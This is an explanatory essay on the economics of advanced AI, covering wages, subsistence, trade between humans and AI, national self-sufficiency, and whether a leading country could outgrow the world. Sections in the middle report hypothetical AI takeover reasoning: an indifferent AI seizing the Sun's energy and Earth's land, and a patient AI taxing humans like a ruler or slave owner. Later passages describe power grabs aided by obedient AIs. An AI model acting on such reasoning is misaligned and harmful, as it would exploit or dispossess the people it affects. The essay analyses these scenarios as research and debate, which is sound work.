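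Restrepo also finds that workers as a group earn at least as much as before AI. If a few of them moved to a zone without AI and worked in the old way, they would produce what they used to. If that were more than they add to the AI economy, then in a competitive market they would already have moved. But particular workers can lose a lot, because when AI becomes able to do the last task that only they could do, their pay can drop suddenly to the cost of the computing that replaces them.

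In Restrepo's basic model, wages level off because the value of a unit of computing settles at a constant. If AI also does research, better technology keeps raising that value, and the formula implies that production workers' wages rise with it. If computing grows by 10 percent a year and ideas get harder to find at a moderate rate (β = 2 in the model), output grows by 15 percent a year and wages by 5 percent. Smith's prediction of rising pay can therefore come true even as labour's share falls towards zero.

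All this describes where the economy ends up, possibly after a very long time. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) points out that physical tasks people find easy, such as handling objects, often take enormous amounts of computing, so people could keep doing them and earning a positive share of income for a long time. They would keep that share forever only if computing stopped growing or some tasks proved impossible to automate, and Restrepo assumes neither happens. Two economists who discussed the model in the newsletter Empiricrafting doubted that labour's share would reach zero in any finite time. One gave a 71 percent chance that real wages will be higher a century after such AI arrives, and the other had no firm view.

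### Wages too low to live on

A trade can benefit both sides and still leave one of them without enough to live on. Suppose food and shelter cost $20 a day, and a worker with no land or savings can do a day's work that would otherwise take $5 of computing. At a wage of $4, the employer saves $1 and the worker earns $4 instead of nothing. Comparative advantage guarantees that both gain from the trade, but the worker still can't afford food and shelter. Barnett (2025) makes this objection in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* and guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100.

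This seems to contradict Restrepo's finding that total wages do not fall, but Restrepo's proof leaves out land. It assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. If workers in the zone without AI also need land and energy, they have to outbid AI owners for them.

Suppose a farmer can grow 2 units of food a day on a plot of land. An AI owner can grow 10 there using computing worth 3 units, and so can afford a rent of up to 7 units a day. A farmer who rents the plot can't match that and loses it, while one who owns it can lease it to the AI owner and live better than before without working. Restrepo makes the same point for the whole economy, where combined income from wages and land does not fall. In this model, people who own land or other scarce resources are safe, but people who have only their labour may not be.

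Smith accepts much of this. Horses were still good at pulling things after cars arrived, but the city land and human care they needed had become more valuable elsewhere. Smith therefore favours laws to keep data centres from using too much land and energy, though perhaps not a hard cap. Energy may also not be the main limit on AI. Chip factories could be the limit instead, since the cost of building one has been doubling about every four years, and a shortage of them doesn't take food or fuel away from people.

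The economist Philip Trammell has tried to work out when full automation lowers wages. In the clearest case, machines substitute closely for human workers and something like land is scarce, so each extra worker or robot adds less than the one before. Trammell thinks this scarcity has little effect at present, because natural resources account for only a small share of total income. If their share were 10 percent, a millionfold increase in workers and machines on the same land would cut wages by about three quarters, under the standard production formula that Barnett uses. Technology that made everything four times as productive would cancel the loss.

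Barnett agrees that technology could keep wages up for many years but not forever. Productivity growth of just 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, adding more AI leaves less land and energy per worker, which pushes wages down. Trammell adds that wages can fall even with plenty of land, if investors stop buying tools for people because robots that work without people earn higher returns.

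Low wages don't necessarily mean poverty, since people can also live on investments or government payments. *Life after work* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), published by Mechanize, a company that sells automation, describes a future in which wages collapse but most people become much richer. For that to happen, most people must own investments or receive a share of the income from those who do. If owners no longer need workers, whether they share that income depends on politics.

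### Work that buyers want a person to do

The ceiling on wages disappears if customers value human involvement for its own sake. In a 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the economist Alex Imas used the term "relational sector" for goods and services whose value lies partly in a person's involvement. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects workers to move into this sector much as 40 percent of the American workforce once moved off farms.

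Imas has some experimental evidence that buyers value scarcity and see less of it in AI's work. In one experiment, people would pay roughly twice as much for the same good once they learned that a random group would be unable to buy it (Fortune, 2026). In a second, this premium shrank sharply when AI had helped make the product, because people assumed that anyone could reproduce it. The experiments don't show how many people could make a living by making goods that buyers see as scarce.

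Restrepo doubts that people will always insist on a human. A patient might give up a human therapist for an AI that matched the best therapists in the world, knew the patient perfectly and was always available. If enough computing can make up for the missing human, there is still a ceiling on pay, though a higher one. *On comparative advantage and AGI* objects that people still keep horses for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car. Demand for services provided by humans could keep some people's pay rising with the incomes of AI owners, but there may not be enough of these jobs. This demand also gives a rich country little reason to pay foreigners, since its own citizens can do many of the jobs.

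### Why people do not trade with ants

People who doubt that a very advanced AI would trade with humans often say that humans don't trade with ants. *We don't trade with ants* (Grace, 2023) argues that we would if we could. A colony of a million ants eats about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar. Grace guesses that the colony could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for $5 a day, while human cleaners in the United States charge about $35 an hour. Ants could also clear out pipes or chase away pests. We don't hire them because we can't tell them what to do or promise to pay them for it.

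AI and people can talk to each other, so this obstacle does not apply to them. But Grace concedes that the comparison is less encouraging in another way, because ants can do things that people cannot, while AI may eventually do everything that people can.

Even with a common language, dealing with people takes effort. In the food and tools example, a worker's daily output saves a fifth of a unit of computing. If instructing the worker and checking the food takes a twentieth of a unit, the trade is still worthwhile. If better algorithms then make computing ten times as productive, the worker's output saves only a fiftieth of a unit, and the trade stops unless dealing with people also takes much less computing than before. AI managers might reduce the amount needed, but that does not follow from the theory of comparative advantage.

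### When taking pays better than trading

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about superintelligent AI, accepts the arithmetic of Ricardo's comparative advantage but thinks it would not protect people. MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* describes an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap so that sunlight reaches Earth would mean giving up less than a billionth of the Sun's energy. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Yudkowsky points out that Arnault's wealth gives him no reason to give a stranger that much.

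To buy the sunlight by working for the AI, people would have to use it to make more of what the AI wants than the AI could make with the same sunlight, and Yudkowsky sees no reason to expect that. Ricardo's theory assumes that both sides survive whether or not they trade. But European settlers in America could gain more by taking the land than by trading with the people who lived on it.

Yudkowsky's argument is about an AI that can take what it wants and cares nothing for people. Owners who can defend their property can sell the sunlight itself, as a farmer can rent out a plot, even if their labour is worth nothing. The AI would also be giving up very little by leaving Earth its sunlight, which supports the other side of the argument. It would leave the sunlight alone if seizing it took slightly more resources than the sunlight is worth, or if it cared about people even a little.

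Thompson is more hopeful, since a patient AI would leave people part of their output even if they could neither punish nor escape it. The economist Mancur Olson had argued the same about self-interested rulers. Let S be what an AI gets by taking everything this year, s what it gets in each later year from people it has ruined, and T what it could take every year in tax without ruining them. Taxing pays at least as well if

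δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

where δ is how much the AI values next year's income compared with this year's. If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, the AI chooses taxation as long as it values next year's income at two thirds of this year's or more. Thompson expects it to be patient, since software has no natural lifespan, and warns that training AI to care only about the short term could make it more dangerous.

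In this case, the AI taxes people rather than trading with them, because taxing brings in more, and it leaves them just enough to keep them producing. Thompson applies the same reasoning to slavery, where a patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education if these raised output. The AI benefits from human output because of comparative advantage, since it can leave simple work to people and save its own computing for harder problems.

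The result holds only if the ruined country is worth less to the AI than the taxed one, which Yudkowsky in effect denies. Suppose the AI could clear the land and earn 50 a year from it with its own machines, instead of the 10 it would get from ruined people. Then s is larger than T, and the AI takes everything, however patient it is. The AI's patience protects people only while their output is worth more to it than what it could make with their land.

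In the conclusion, Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient AI, which would have little reason to steal but might still harm people by accident, for example through pollution. Thompson suggests that people could pay it to stop, if such a deal were cheap to write and enforce. But it is hard to see what people could offer an AI that wants nothing they have. An AI that needs no human work might still want people's land, which would give it a reason to steal.

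### A model in which the strong and the weak do not trade

*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which people and far stronger AIs do not trade at all. A fixed amount of money circulates among several agents, which may be people, AIs or whole countries. Each agent decides how to divide its spending between its own products and those of others. What a dollar buys depends only on the buyer and the seller. Agents care about the long run, so they consider whether the money they spend will come back to them.

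With two agents, neither buys from the other unless the other's products give it at least twice as much value per dollar as its own. Suppose B spends all its money on A's products. A ends up with all the money if it buys only from itself, but with half if it spends everything on B's products. With half the money, A needs at least twice as much value per dollar for buying from B to be worthwhile.

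Cai and colleagues then consider two powerful AIs and two people, and assume that every buyer gets more for a dollar from either AI than from either person. The AIs never buy from the people, because they get more by spending the money on their own products. The people then stop buying from the AIs, because the money they spent would never come back to them. Each group trades only within itself, and the AIs add nothing to the people's welfare.

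This does not refute Ricardo, because the assumption about sellers rules out comparative advantage from the start. In the food and tools example, workers are worse at making both goods but can sell food more cheaply than the AI owner can make it. In the model of Cai and colleagues, sellers do not offer different kinds of goods and cannot cut their prices, so AIs have no reason to buy from people. People are no worse off than before AI arrived, as long as they keep the land and energy they need to supply each other.

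## How self-sufficient AI can make a country

Economists measure how self-sufficient a country is by estimating how much income it would lose if it stopped all trade with other countries. Hardly any country has done this, so they have little direct evidence. The United States imposed an embargo in the early nineteenth century, but its economy then is a poor guide to today's. Economists therefore base their estimates on how much a country imports and how easily it could replace those imports.

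### The cost of ending trade

Arkolakis, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2012), in *New Trade Models, Same Old Gains?*, showed that many standard trade models give the same formula for the loss:

loss = 1 − L^(1/e)

The loss is expressed as a fraction of the country's real income, and L is the share of spending that goes to domestic goods. The *trade elasticity*, e, measures how readily buyers switch between foreign and domestic goods. If foreign goods become 1 percent more expensive relative to domestic goods, spending on imports falls by about e percent relative to spending on domestic goods.

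The simplest of these models shows where the formula comes from. Let h be the price of home-made goods and P the average price of everything people buy, including imports. The share of spending that goes to home-made goods is then L = (P/h)^e. Imports keep P below h, and the cheaper they are, the smaller L is. If trade ends, people can buy only home-made goods, so the average price rises from P to h. An income that used to buy one unit now buys P/h units, which equals L^(1/e).

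In 2000, imports took 7 percent of US spending, so L, the share spent on domestic goods, was 0.93. With an elasticity of 5, ending trade would have cost the United States about 1.4 percent of its income. If AI let the country make most of what it imports and L rose to 0.98, the loss would fall to about 0.4 percent. With the same elasticity, L would reach 0.98 if imported goods became only about 30 percent more expensive relative to domestic ones.

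| Share of spending on home-made goods | Loss if e = 10 | Loss if e = 5 | Loss if e = 2 | Loss if e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.93 | 0.7% | 1.4% | 3.6% | 7.0% |
| 0.70 | 3.5% | 6.9% | 16.3% | 30.0% |

If AI also quadrupled US income, losing 0.4 percent of the new income would still cost the country slightly more in dollars than losing 1.4 percent of the old income.

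Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2018), in *The US Gains from Trade*, compare measuring the gains from trade to working out what a new breakfast cereal is worth to shoppers. Shoppers would hardly miss the cereal if they spent little on it or if other cereals were almost as good. The United States spends little on imports because it is large and because most of its spending goes to services, which are harder to trade. Belgium spends more than 30 percent on imports and would lose 7.7 percent of its income without trade.

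The results in the table depend heavily on the elasticity, and economists disagree about its size. The median estimate in one survey of the literature is 5, but *The Long and Short (Run) of Trade Elasticities* (Boehm, Levchenko and Pandalai-Nayar, 2023) found a much lower figure. The study looked for tariff changes that the affected exporters had not caused. World Trade Organization rules generally require a member to charge all other members the same tariff, so when a country changes a tariff because of its main suppliers, the change also applies to minor ones. Using data on 183 economies from 1995 to 2018, the study compared these minor suppliers with exporters whose separate trade agreements shielded them from the change.

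A 1 percent rise in the tariff-inclusive price cut the value of imports, excluding the tariff, by 0.76 percent in the following year and by about 2 percent after seven to ten years. The formula uses buyers' total spending, including the tariff, and that spending falls by only about 1 percent in the long run. With an elasticity of 1, the US loss in 2000 would have been 7 percent of income, about five times the usual estimate.

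### Why the simple formula gives too small a loss

The basic formula treats all goods as a single industry, so it understates the loss when a country makes almost none of certain goods. Suppose a country makes 93 percent of what it buys. If that share is the same for every good, the loss at an elasticity of 5 is 1.4 percent. Now suppose the country makes only 1 percent of one group of goods, which accounts for 7 percent of its spending, and makes all of its other goods. Its total imports are about the same, but the loss is 6.2 percent. If that group is also hard to replace, with an elasticity of 1, the loss is 28 percent.

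Counting imported parts and materials makes the loss larger. A car built in the United States may have a German transmission, so cutting off imports also makes American-made cars more expensive. This raises costs for firms that use those cars, and for their customers. If goods from other firms make up half of every firm's costs, the single-industry loss rises from 1.4 to about 2.9 percent.

Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare estimate that without trade, the United States in 2008 would have lost 1.8 percent of GDP in a model with one industry, 4.4 percent with many industries, and 8.3 percent with many industries and imported inputs. Levchenko and Zhang similarly found that formulas with a single industry can understate the gains from trade by as much as two thirds. The larger figures may be too high, though, because they are calculated as if people keep spending the same share of their income on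 a type of good however expensive it becomes. In practice, people would probably shift some of that spending to other goods.

Even at the high end, the United States would keep about 92 percent of its income without trade. In the bargaining model, its outside option therefore looks nearly as good as its current deal. That seems hard to reconcile with its reliance on foreign chip factories. One reason is that the formula assumes the same elasticity even as imports fall to zero. Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare warn that demand may become much less responsive near that point, especially if a country needs a raw material it doesn't have. They expect this to matter little for the United States, which has plenty of natural resources, and much more for countries with few.

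The other part is time, because the formula compares an economy that trades with one that has fully adjusted to doing without. After a sudden cut, workers and machines are still in the wrong industries, and the factories that would replace the imports do not exist yet. Losses are high at first and shrink as the economy adjusts, which took seven to ten years after the much smaller shocks that Boehm and colleagues studied. Their first-year estimate of the elasticity is too low to use in the formula. After correcting for tariffs, it would have the wrong sign, meaning that buyers would spend more on imports after a price rise than before it.

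Forethought assumes a much larger loss to explore what would happen if trade ended suddenly after AI had automated most work. In this scenario, which is not an estimate, every country's output briefly falls to a third of its previous level. Forethought considers gradual separation more plausible, because a country could then replace its imports one by one, and its output would grow more slowly but not fall. Whether a leading country would accept even a temporary loss depends on what it hoped to gain over its rivals.

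### How AI could replace imports

Countries import many goods because foreign workers make them more cheaply. If machines do the work and cost about the same everywhere, low wages abroad no longer make imports cheaper. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a future in which robots take over much of mining, manufacturing and farming, so countries rely less and less on trade. Cheap solar power reduces their need for foreign fuel. Governments that want independence sometimes produce goods at home even when importing is more efficient. In this scenario, as countries come to see each other as expendable, trade-based diplomacy becomes less effective and they prepare for war.

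This is one of several scenarios in a paper on how AI could lead to the death of nearly everyone, and the paper presents it as a possibility to avoid. The paper contains no estimate of how far trade would fall. Its economic starting point is reasonable, however, because goods made with cheap labour are an important part of what rich countries gain from trade. Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare report a version of the calculation in which some countries' products are harder to replace than others'. In that version, US gains from trade grew from about 1.3 percent in 1995 to 2.3 percent in 2011, partly because the US was buying more from poorer countries such as China, whose workers and factories were poor substitutes for its own. Treating every country's products as equally hard to replace gives a smaller increase, from 1.1 to 1.5 percent. AI that could do the work of those foreign factories would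 remove some of the most valuable trade first.

Automation could also move production out of the leading country. Kranz (2026), in *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security*, points out that factories with few workers can relocate more easily, so a country that taxes or regulates AI may lose them to one that does not. Forethought expects most manufacturing to take place outside the United States even if US companies have a large lead in AI, because most of the world's factories and workers are elsewhere. For example, robots built in Germany would build the next generation of robots there. The United States might then import most of its machines despite its lead in AI.

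### Chips, minerals and time

Advanced chips are the clearest example of an import that money can't quickly replace. The Dutch company ASML has been the only commercial supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print their finest patterns. Most of the factories that make these chips are in Taiwan. TSMC, Taiwan's largest chipmaker, has opened a factory in Arizona, but it still needs ASML's machines. Forethought imagines the United States having to repeat all of ASML's progress before it could produce more chips.

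AI might speed up that rediscovery by doing much of the design work. But it would still have to build and test the machines, find out why they failed, and rebuild them, and the suppliers of lenses, lasers and pure chemicals would have to do the same. More computing would not necessarily make each round faster. A country might therefore become self-sufficient in software and research many years before it could make the chips they run on.

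Automated mines can make poor mineral deposits worth digging, but they can't supply a mineral that a country doesn't have. Some shortages come more from a lack of refining than from a lack of ore. Rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets and many weapons, occur in many countries, but China does most of the refining. Other countries can build refineries, and cheap automated labour would help, though the plants still take years to build.

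Governments' own targets show how far they were from self-sufficiency in 2026. Kranz lists several. China set a goal of meeting 70 percent of its chip demand with domestic production. The European Union wants enough factories by 2030 to supply at least 40 percent of the solar panels, batteries and other clean energy equipment it installs each year. The US Department of Defense wants a domestic supply of rare earths that covers all defence needs. A country that reached a 70 percent target could still lack the most advanced chips, because the target covers all chips, including the cheap ones in washing machines.

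Solar power shows that the kind of import matters as well as the amount. A country that replaces foreign gas with solar panels may have to import the panels, mostly from China. But if China stops selling them, the panels already on roofs keep working for decades, while a gas power station stops when its fuel runs out. Chips also keep working after the supply stops, though not for as long. A country that lost its supply could keep running the AI it had but would struggle to expand it, which would matter most during a race to build more.

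A small import can give its supplier a lot of power. Kranz models a rival that threatens to cut off trade in order to win a concession. How much it can win depends on how much each side would suffer politically from shortages, and on what other countries could still supply. Buying from a rival is safer if the rival needs the buyer's market. If AI made the rival self-sufficient, the rival could stop selling with little harm to itself. Self-sufficiency may benefit a country mainly by reducing others' power over it, even if it adds almost nothing to national income.

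Countries can pursue supply targets without giving up most of their trade, but separate national policies are likely to destroy more trade than necessary. In an example from Kranz, when two countries with strong security concerns each choose their own tariffs and export subsidies, at least half of all products stop crossing the border. Kranz instead proposes that exporters earn a certificate for each unit they sell abroad and importers hand one in for each unit they bring in. The government auctions extra certificates if it is willing to let the country import more than it exports. This limits net imports, so home production can't fall below the target, but every product is still traded. Kranz says the possibility of AI transforming the economy was an important reason for writing the paper.

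### What industrial robots did to trade

Robots already do some of the work that rich countries used to buy from poorer ones, so their effect on trade is the closest thing to direct evidence. In *Robots, Tasks, and Trade*, Bastos, Artuc and Rijkers (2020) studied trade from 1995 to 2015 between 26 richer countries in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and 181 countries outside it. Companies may buy robots because of foreign competition, which would make it hard to tell cause from effect, so the researchers predicted each industry's robot use from the share of its work that robots could do, the country's initial income and the number of robots in the world.

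A 10 percent increase in robots per hour worked raised an industry's imports from non-OECD countries by 6.1 percent and its exports to them by 11.8 percent. The growth in imports came mainly from parts and components. Robots made production cheaper, so factories in rich countries expanded and needed more parts. The result was similar without the car, plastics and metal industries, which use the most robots.

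Studies of particular places are less encouraging. *Robots and Reshoring* (Faber, 2020) compared local labour markets in Mexico between 1990 and 2015, some of which had specialised early in exports that robots in the US later began to make. Faber used robot purchases in other countries to predict those in the US, because US companies might have bought robots for reasons connected with Mexico. In an area with average exposure to US robots, the share of people in work grew by 0.43 percentage points less than it would have with no exposure, which amounts to about 270,000 fewer jobs across the country. Exports and the number of export factories fell by similar proportions, and male machine operators with little education were among those who lost most.

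*Does Automation in Rich Countries Hurt Developing Ones?* (Artuc, Christiaensen and Winkler, 2019) found a milder effect in Mexico between 2004 and 2014. One more US robot per thousand workers, about twice the actual increase, reduced the growth of exports per worker to the United States by 6.7 percent. It did not reduce overall wage employment, perhaps because workers found other jobs. Faber's national total may overstate the job losses for a similar reason. It adds up differences between places, and people in less exposed places may have gained some of the work that others lost.

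Production that returned home did not bring back the jobs that had left. *Robots, reshoring, and the lot of low-skilled workers*, by Krenz, Prettner and Strulik, uses records of what industries around the world buy from each other to measure *reshoring*, the return of production that companies had moved abroad. One more robot per thousand manufacturing workers was associated with 3.5 percent more reshoring. In an earlier version of the paper, which used data on robots in similar countries to separate cause from effect, the figure was 2.5 percent. Reshoring was associated with better pay and more jobs for highly skilled workers, but not for others. Both figures are percentage changes in reshoring, so they don't show that total trade fell.

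These results conflict less than they seem to, because an industry can import more parts overall while buying less of what particular Mexican towns used to make. The studies also cover different countries. Faber notes that in an earlier version of the study by Bastos and colleagues, robots did not raise imports from poorer countries when the United States was considered alone.

For AI that can do most work, the Mexican results are probably the better guide, because they concern work that machines in the richer country could do instead. The growth in imports that Bastos and colleagues found depended on robots' limits. Their model assumes that only people can do some tasks, and poorer countries gain because expanding factories in rich countries buy more parts from them. If machines in the rich country could make those parts more cheaply too, the factories would buy the extra parts at home.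 Some trade could continue through comparative advantage, but none of these studies measured an economy in which machines had no such limits.

### Trade forecasts and the trade in AI equipment

The World Trade Organization's *World Trade Report 2025* projected that AI would make world trade 34 to 37 percent larger in 2040 than it would otherwise be, depending on how well poorer countries keep up. World GDP would be only 12 to 13 percent larger, so countries would depend on each other more. In these simulations, AI makes trade cheaper, for example by helping companies with translation, transport and customs rules, and companies also sell AI services across borders.

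Spread over 15 years, the GDP gain adds about 0.8 percentage points a year to growth. That is a large improvement in productivity, but far less than one would expect if machines replaced most labour, so countries in this forecast still have different strengths and need each other's workers. The projection is reasonable evidence about the next few years of AI in ordinary businesses, but not about whether trade would survive once one country's machines could make nearly everything.

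Building AI has increased trade so far. According to the World Trade Organization, chips, servers and other AI-related goods accounted for nearly half of the growth in world goods trade in the first half of 2025. No country could have built its data centres as quickly using only its own factories. But some of these imports are machines for automating work, and a country that buys enough of them may later need fewer other imports.

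## Why a leading country might withhold AI even at a cost

Selling AI abroad can make a country richer but still leave it weaker relative to a rival. A government that fears the rival may therefore turn down profitable sales. This could limit the spread of AI long before any country becomes self-sufficient.

### When states care about relative gains

In 1991, the political scientists Robert Powell and Duncan Snidal separately worked out when a state should refuse a profitable deal because the other side gains more from it.

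Powell, in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, assumed that states want only their own prosperity. Even so, a state may refuse a deal that benefits both sides if the other side could use its larger gain to attack later. If a stronger state can profit from war, falling behind now means losing wealth later. States can accept unequal deals when war would leave even the winner worse off. Nuclear weapons make war very destructive, so they should make unequal deals easier to accept. AI that weakened nuclear deterrence would make such deals harder to accept.

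Snidal's *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* examines how the importance of relative gains depends on the number of states. Suppose a deal gives country A 10 and country B 20. If they are the only two countries, A falls 10 behind. If there are three others that gain nothing, A gains 10 while the other four countries gain 5 on average, so A improves its position relative to most of the world. By refusing the deal, A would avoid falling behind B but give up its gain over the other three. Relative gains therefore matter most when two countries are far more powerful than the rest, as the United States and China now are in AI. They give the United States a much stronger reason to withhold AI from China than from Brazil.

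Dale Copeland's *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) adds that the trade a state expects in the future restrains it more than the trade it has now. A country that depends on imports and expects to keep getting them has a lot to lose from war. If it expects its suppliers to cut it off, the same dependence becomes a reason to fight while it still can. One of Copeland's cases is Japan, which relied on American oil, lost it in the summer of 1941 and attacked Pearl Harbor that December. By this reasoning, heavy trade in AI would not keep the peace if the follower expected the leader to stop selling.

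### How a larger economy could pull away

Relative gains would matter far more if a lead grew by itself. In a 2025 Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world, Tom Davidson argued that a lead could do so.

Countries have recently doubled their output roughly every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same steady rate, the larger one stays the same number of times larger. But once machines do the work, a country can spend its output on more machine workers, which produce more output, and growth may keep speeding up. Forethought represents this with the equation

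Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is output at the start, t is the number of years since then, and k is a constant that sets the pace. Under this equation an economy's growth rate is always k times its output, so an economy that is twice as large grows twice as fast.

Suppose two economies start at 60 and 40, don't trade, and both have a k of 1/6000. The larger one initially grows 1 percent a year and the smaller one about 0.7 percent.

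| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 50 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 90 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 99 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

For most of the century the lead grows slowly, and then the smaller economy becomes almost irrelevant within a decade, although its output never falls. The equation gives the larger economy infinite output in year 100, so it can only describe growth until physical limits stop that growth. By year 99 the larger economy is doubling every six months, and Forethought thinks doubling times of weeks are plausible at the limits of technology.

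### Trade and the size of the bloc

Trade changes the result, because countries that trade freely grow more like one economy. If the two economies in the table pooled completely, their growth would depend on their combined output of 100. The larger one would keep its 60 percent share and produce 360 in year 50, three times what it produces alone. Refusing to trade would cut its output that year by two thirds but raise its share from 60 to 67 percent.

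How bad this bargain is depends on the pace of growth. The larger economy reaches an output of 3,600 in year 59 with trade and in year 98 without it, a delay of 39 years. If everything happened 40 times as fast, the delay would be about one year, which a government might accept in return for lasting dominance over its rivals. Forethought suggests that the sacrifice could eventually be as small as a few weeks of slower growth.

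A country with less than half of world output can't win this way. The United States produces about 25 percent, so the other countries could form a bloc with 75 percent and outgrow it. AI might raise the American share above half first. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, as Forethought thinks Britain's did in the industrial revolution, the share would rise to a little over 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

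Even a country that large would depend on foreign goods. In its scenario of a sudden break, Forethought assumes that every country loses the same fraction of its output, which leaves the leader's share unchanged. If the larger economy in the table instead fell from 60 to 20 while the smaller one fell only from 40 to 27, the leader would fall behind, with 43 percent of the total. A leader that depends on foreign chip equipment might well suffer the larger loss. But it might not have to go through with a break, because Forethought thinks it could use the threat of one to get a trade deal that preserves its lead.

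Allies also have to consider whether they could be excluded next. If 100 people have equal shares of the economy, 51 of them can outgrow the other 49 by trading only with each other. Then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first group. Forethought thinks they might join anyway for several reasons, including recklessness and AI-enabled promises never to split again, but it finds two other reasons more convincing. A shared ideology could hold a bloc of democracies together, and a single country's government can stop half of its economy from breaking away.

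A lead in output would be temporary if the leader reached the limits of technology and others caught up. But a country with 90 percent of world output could use its lead to claim most of the solar system's energy and materials, which other countries could not copy the way they could copy technology.

### Whether followers can keep up by copying

Forethought considers copying the most serious obstacle to dominance. The leader has to discover each technology, while followers can learn from what it sells and publishes. When OpenAI announced o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, it published a graph of how performance improved with more computing. Forethought thinks this alone made similar systems much easier to build. Customers can also train their own models on the answers of a model they pay to use, which is called *distillation*. Engineers can take apart a robot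 or a phone to see how it works.

To stop all this, the government would have to block sales that its own companies want to make, and those companies would lose revenue, perhaps to Chinese competitors. Much of the public would also object to making the whole world poorer, including other democracies, so that one country could dominate. Forethought therefore concludes that a leader could outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, well-coordinated effort to block diffusion, and it is unsure whether any leader would make one. It thinks the most likely route is for the United States and its allies to extend their export controls on AI chips against authoritarian countries. A small group that seized power could also block diffusion, using obedient AIs to run the government and much of the economy.

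Without such an effort, Forethought expects technology to spread, because American companies would profit from using their AI in foreign factories. But Forethought leaves open whether American companies could keep the gains anyway, perhaps by buying up foreign factories or instructing their AIs not to help anyone copy their technology.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, replied that blocking diffusion would take much less effort than this. Engineers reverse-engineer foreign products at human speed. If the leader's technology advances 100 times faster than normal, a follower that needs two years to copy a product ends up with one that is 200 years of normal progress out of date. Leaks would also become rarer, because AIs would do the research and no human employee would know the secrets. Kokotajlo thinks that even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world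 if it had a large enough head start and nobody attacked or blockaded it.

Davidson answered that followers would have AI too. If their AI made copying 100 times faster, the two years would shrink to about a week. He added that selling and publishing had probably spread more AI technology than spying had. Kokotajlo responded that AI only six months behind would be far weaker during a period of very rapid progress. Davidson accepted that copying might then be too slow for a while, but he expected followers to catch up once software progress levelled off, if building factories and robots still took years.

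The two disagree mainly about whether the leader could multiply its equipment before others had comparable AI. Forethought calculates how fast a single company would have to do this. If the company owned $1 trillion of productive equipment and kept its lead in AI for nine more months, the equipment would have to double every month to overtake the roughly $400 trillion owned by the rest of the world. Forethought first estimated that equipment would take about a year to double once AI matched human abilities, but later came to think faster doubling was more plausible. At one doubling a year, the company would need almost nine years, which would give followers plenty of time to develop comparable AI.

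### When a lead lasts

In Forethought's equation, the larger economy wins because it is larger. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, asks when a lead grows even though followers are copying. The model tracks how much better the leader's AI is (the quality gap) and how much more widely the leader uses AI (the use gap). In the simplest case,

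change in quality gap = β × use gap − a × quality gap

change in use gap = ρ × quality gap − c × use gap

Here a and c measure how fast followers close each gap. β measures how much the leader learns by using AI widely, and ρ measures how much improvements in AI widen its use. The lead grows if β × ρ is larger than a × c.

For example, suppose the two gaps start out equal and followers close each at 20 percent a year, so a and c are 0.2. If β and ρ are 0.1, both gaps shrink at 10 percent a year and the early lead is temporary. If β and ρ are 0.3, both gaps grow at 10 percent a year, which Sytsma calls a *decisive economic advantage*. This doesn't require AI that improves itself. But if better AI speeds up AI research enough, a becomes negative, meaning the quality gap grows even without the effect of wider use, and the lead lasts even if β and ρ are zero.

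A shortage of chips slows the leader at first, because it can't run as much AI as it wants. But the shortage can also protect its lead. A richer country can buy more chips, run more AI, learn more from it and become richer still, while the follower can't afford to keep up.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, each covering 20 years, with widely varying assumptions. The lead faded in about a fifth of them. In about half, the leader ended up with at least 100 times the follower's income, and in 96 percent of those cases AI progress was self-reinforcing. In the rest, the lead was growing slowly and averaged only about 30 percent by the end.

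These figures are not probabilities, because they depend on the range of values Sytsma chose for the number that governs the quality gap. He drew it evenly from between −0.3 and 0.5, and progress is self-reinforcing whenever it is positive, so about five eighths of the simulations had self-reinforcing progress by assumption. The results on what followers can do are more useful. In another set of simulations, the follower acted once the leader was five times as rich, for example by restricting the leader's supply of chips and other hardware. A medium-strength effort prevented a hundredfold gap in 68 percent of cases without self-reinforcing progress, but in only 6 percent of cases with it. Acting earlier generally worked better. The model has no trade in goods, so it leaves out what these restrictions would cost the follower.

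### What countries without frontier AI can offer

Followers can restrict the leader's supplies only if they have something it needs. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace considers what the leader might need from countries with no company building *frontier AI*, meaning the most capable models. Leicht expects most of these countries' economies to keep growing, but more slowly than the leaders'. They could end up richer than today and still have no say in world affairs.

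Some countries, including South Korea, the Netherlands and Taiwan, already have strong positions in the chip industry. South Korea makes the fast memory that AI chips use. Germany, Italy and Japan have skilled manufacturers, and India produces medicines. Someone still has to make the drugs and robots that an AI designs. Leicht also counts tourism, healthcare and crafts, though these give a country something to sell more than a way to pressure others.

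A country without such industries can offer land, electricity, money or public tolerance for American data centres, in exchange for guaranteed access to the models that run there. Leicht thinks the United States would find such a deal hard to break, because it would lose computing power that is already built and paid for. Countries that host American military bases might get access without building anything.

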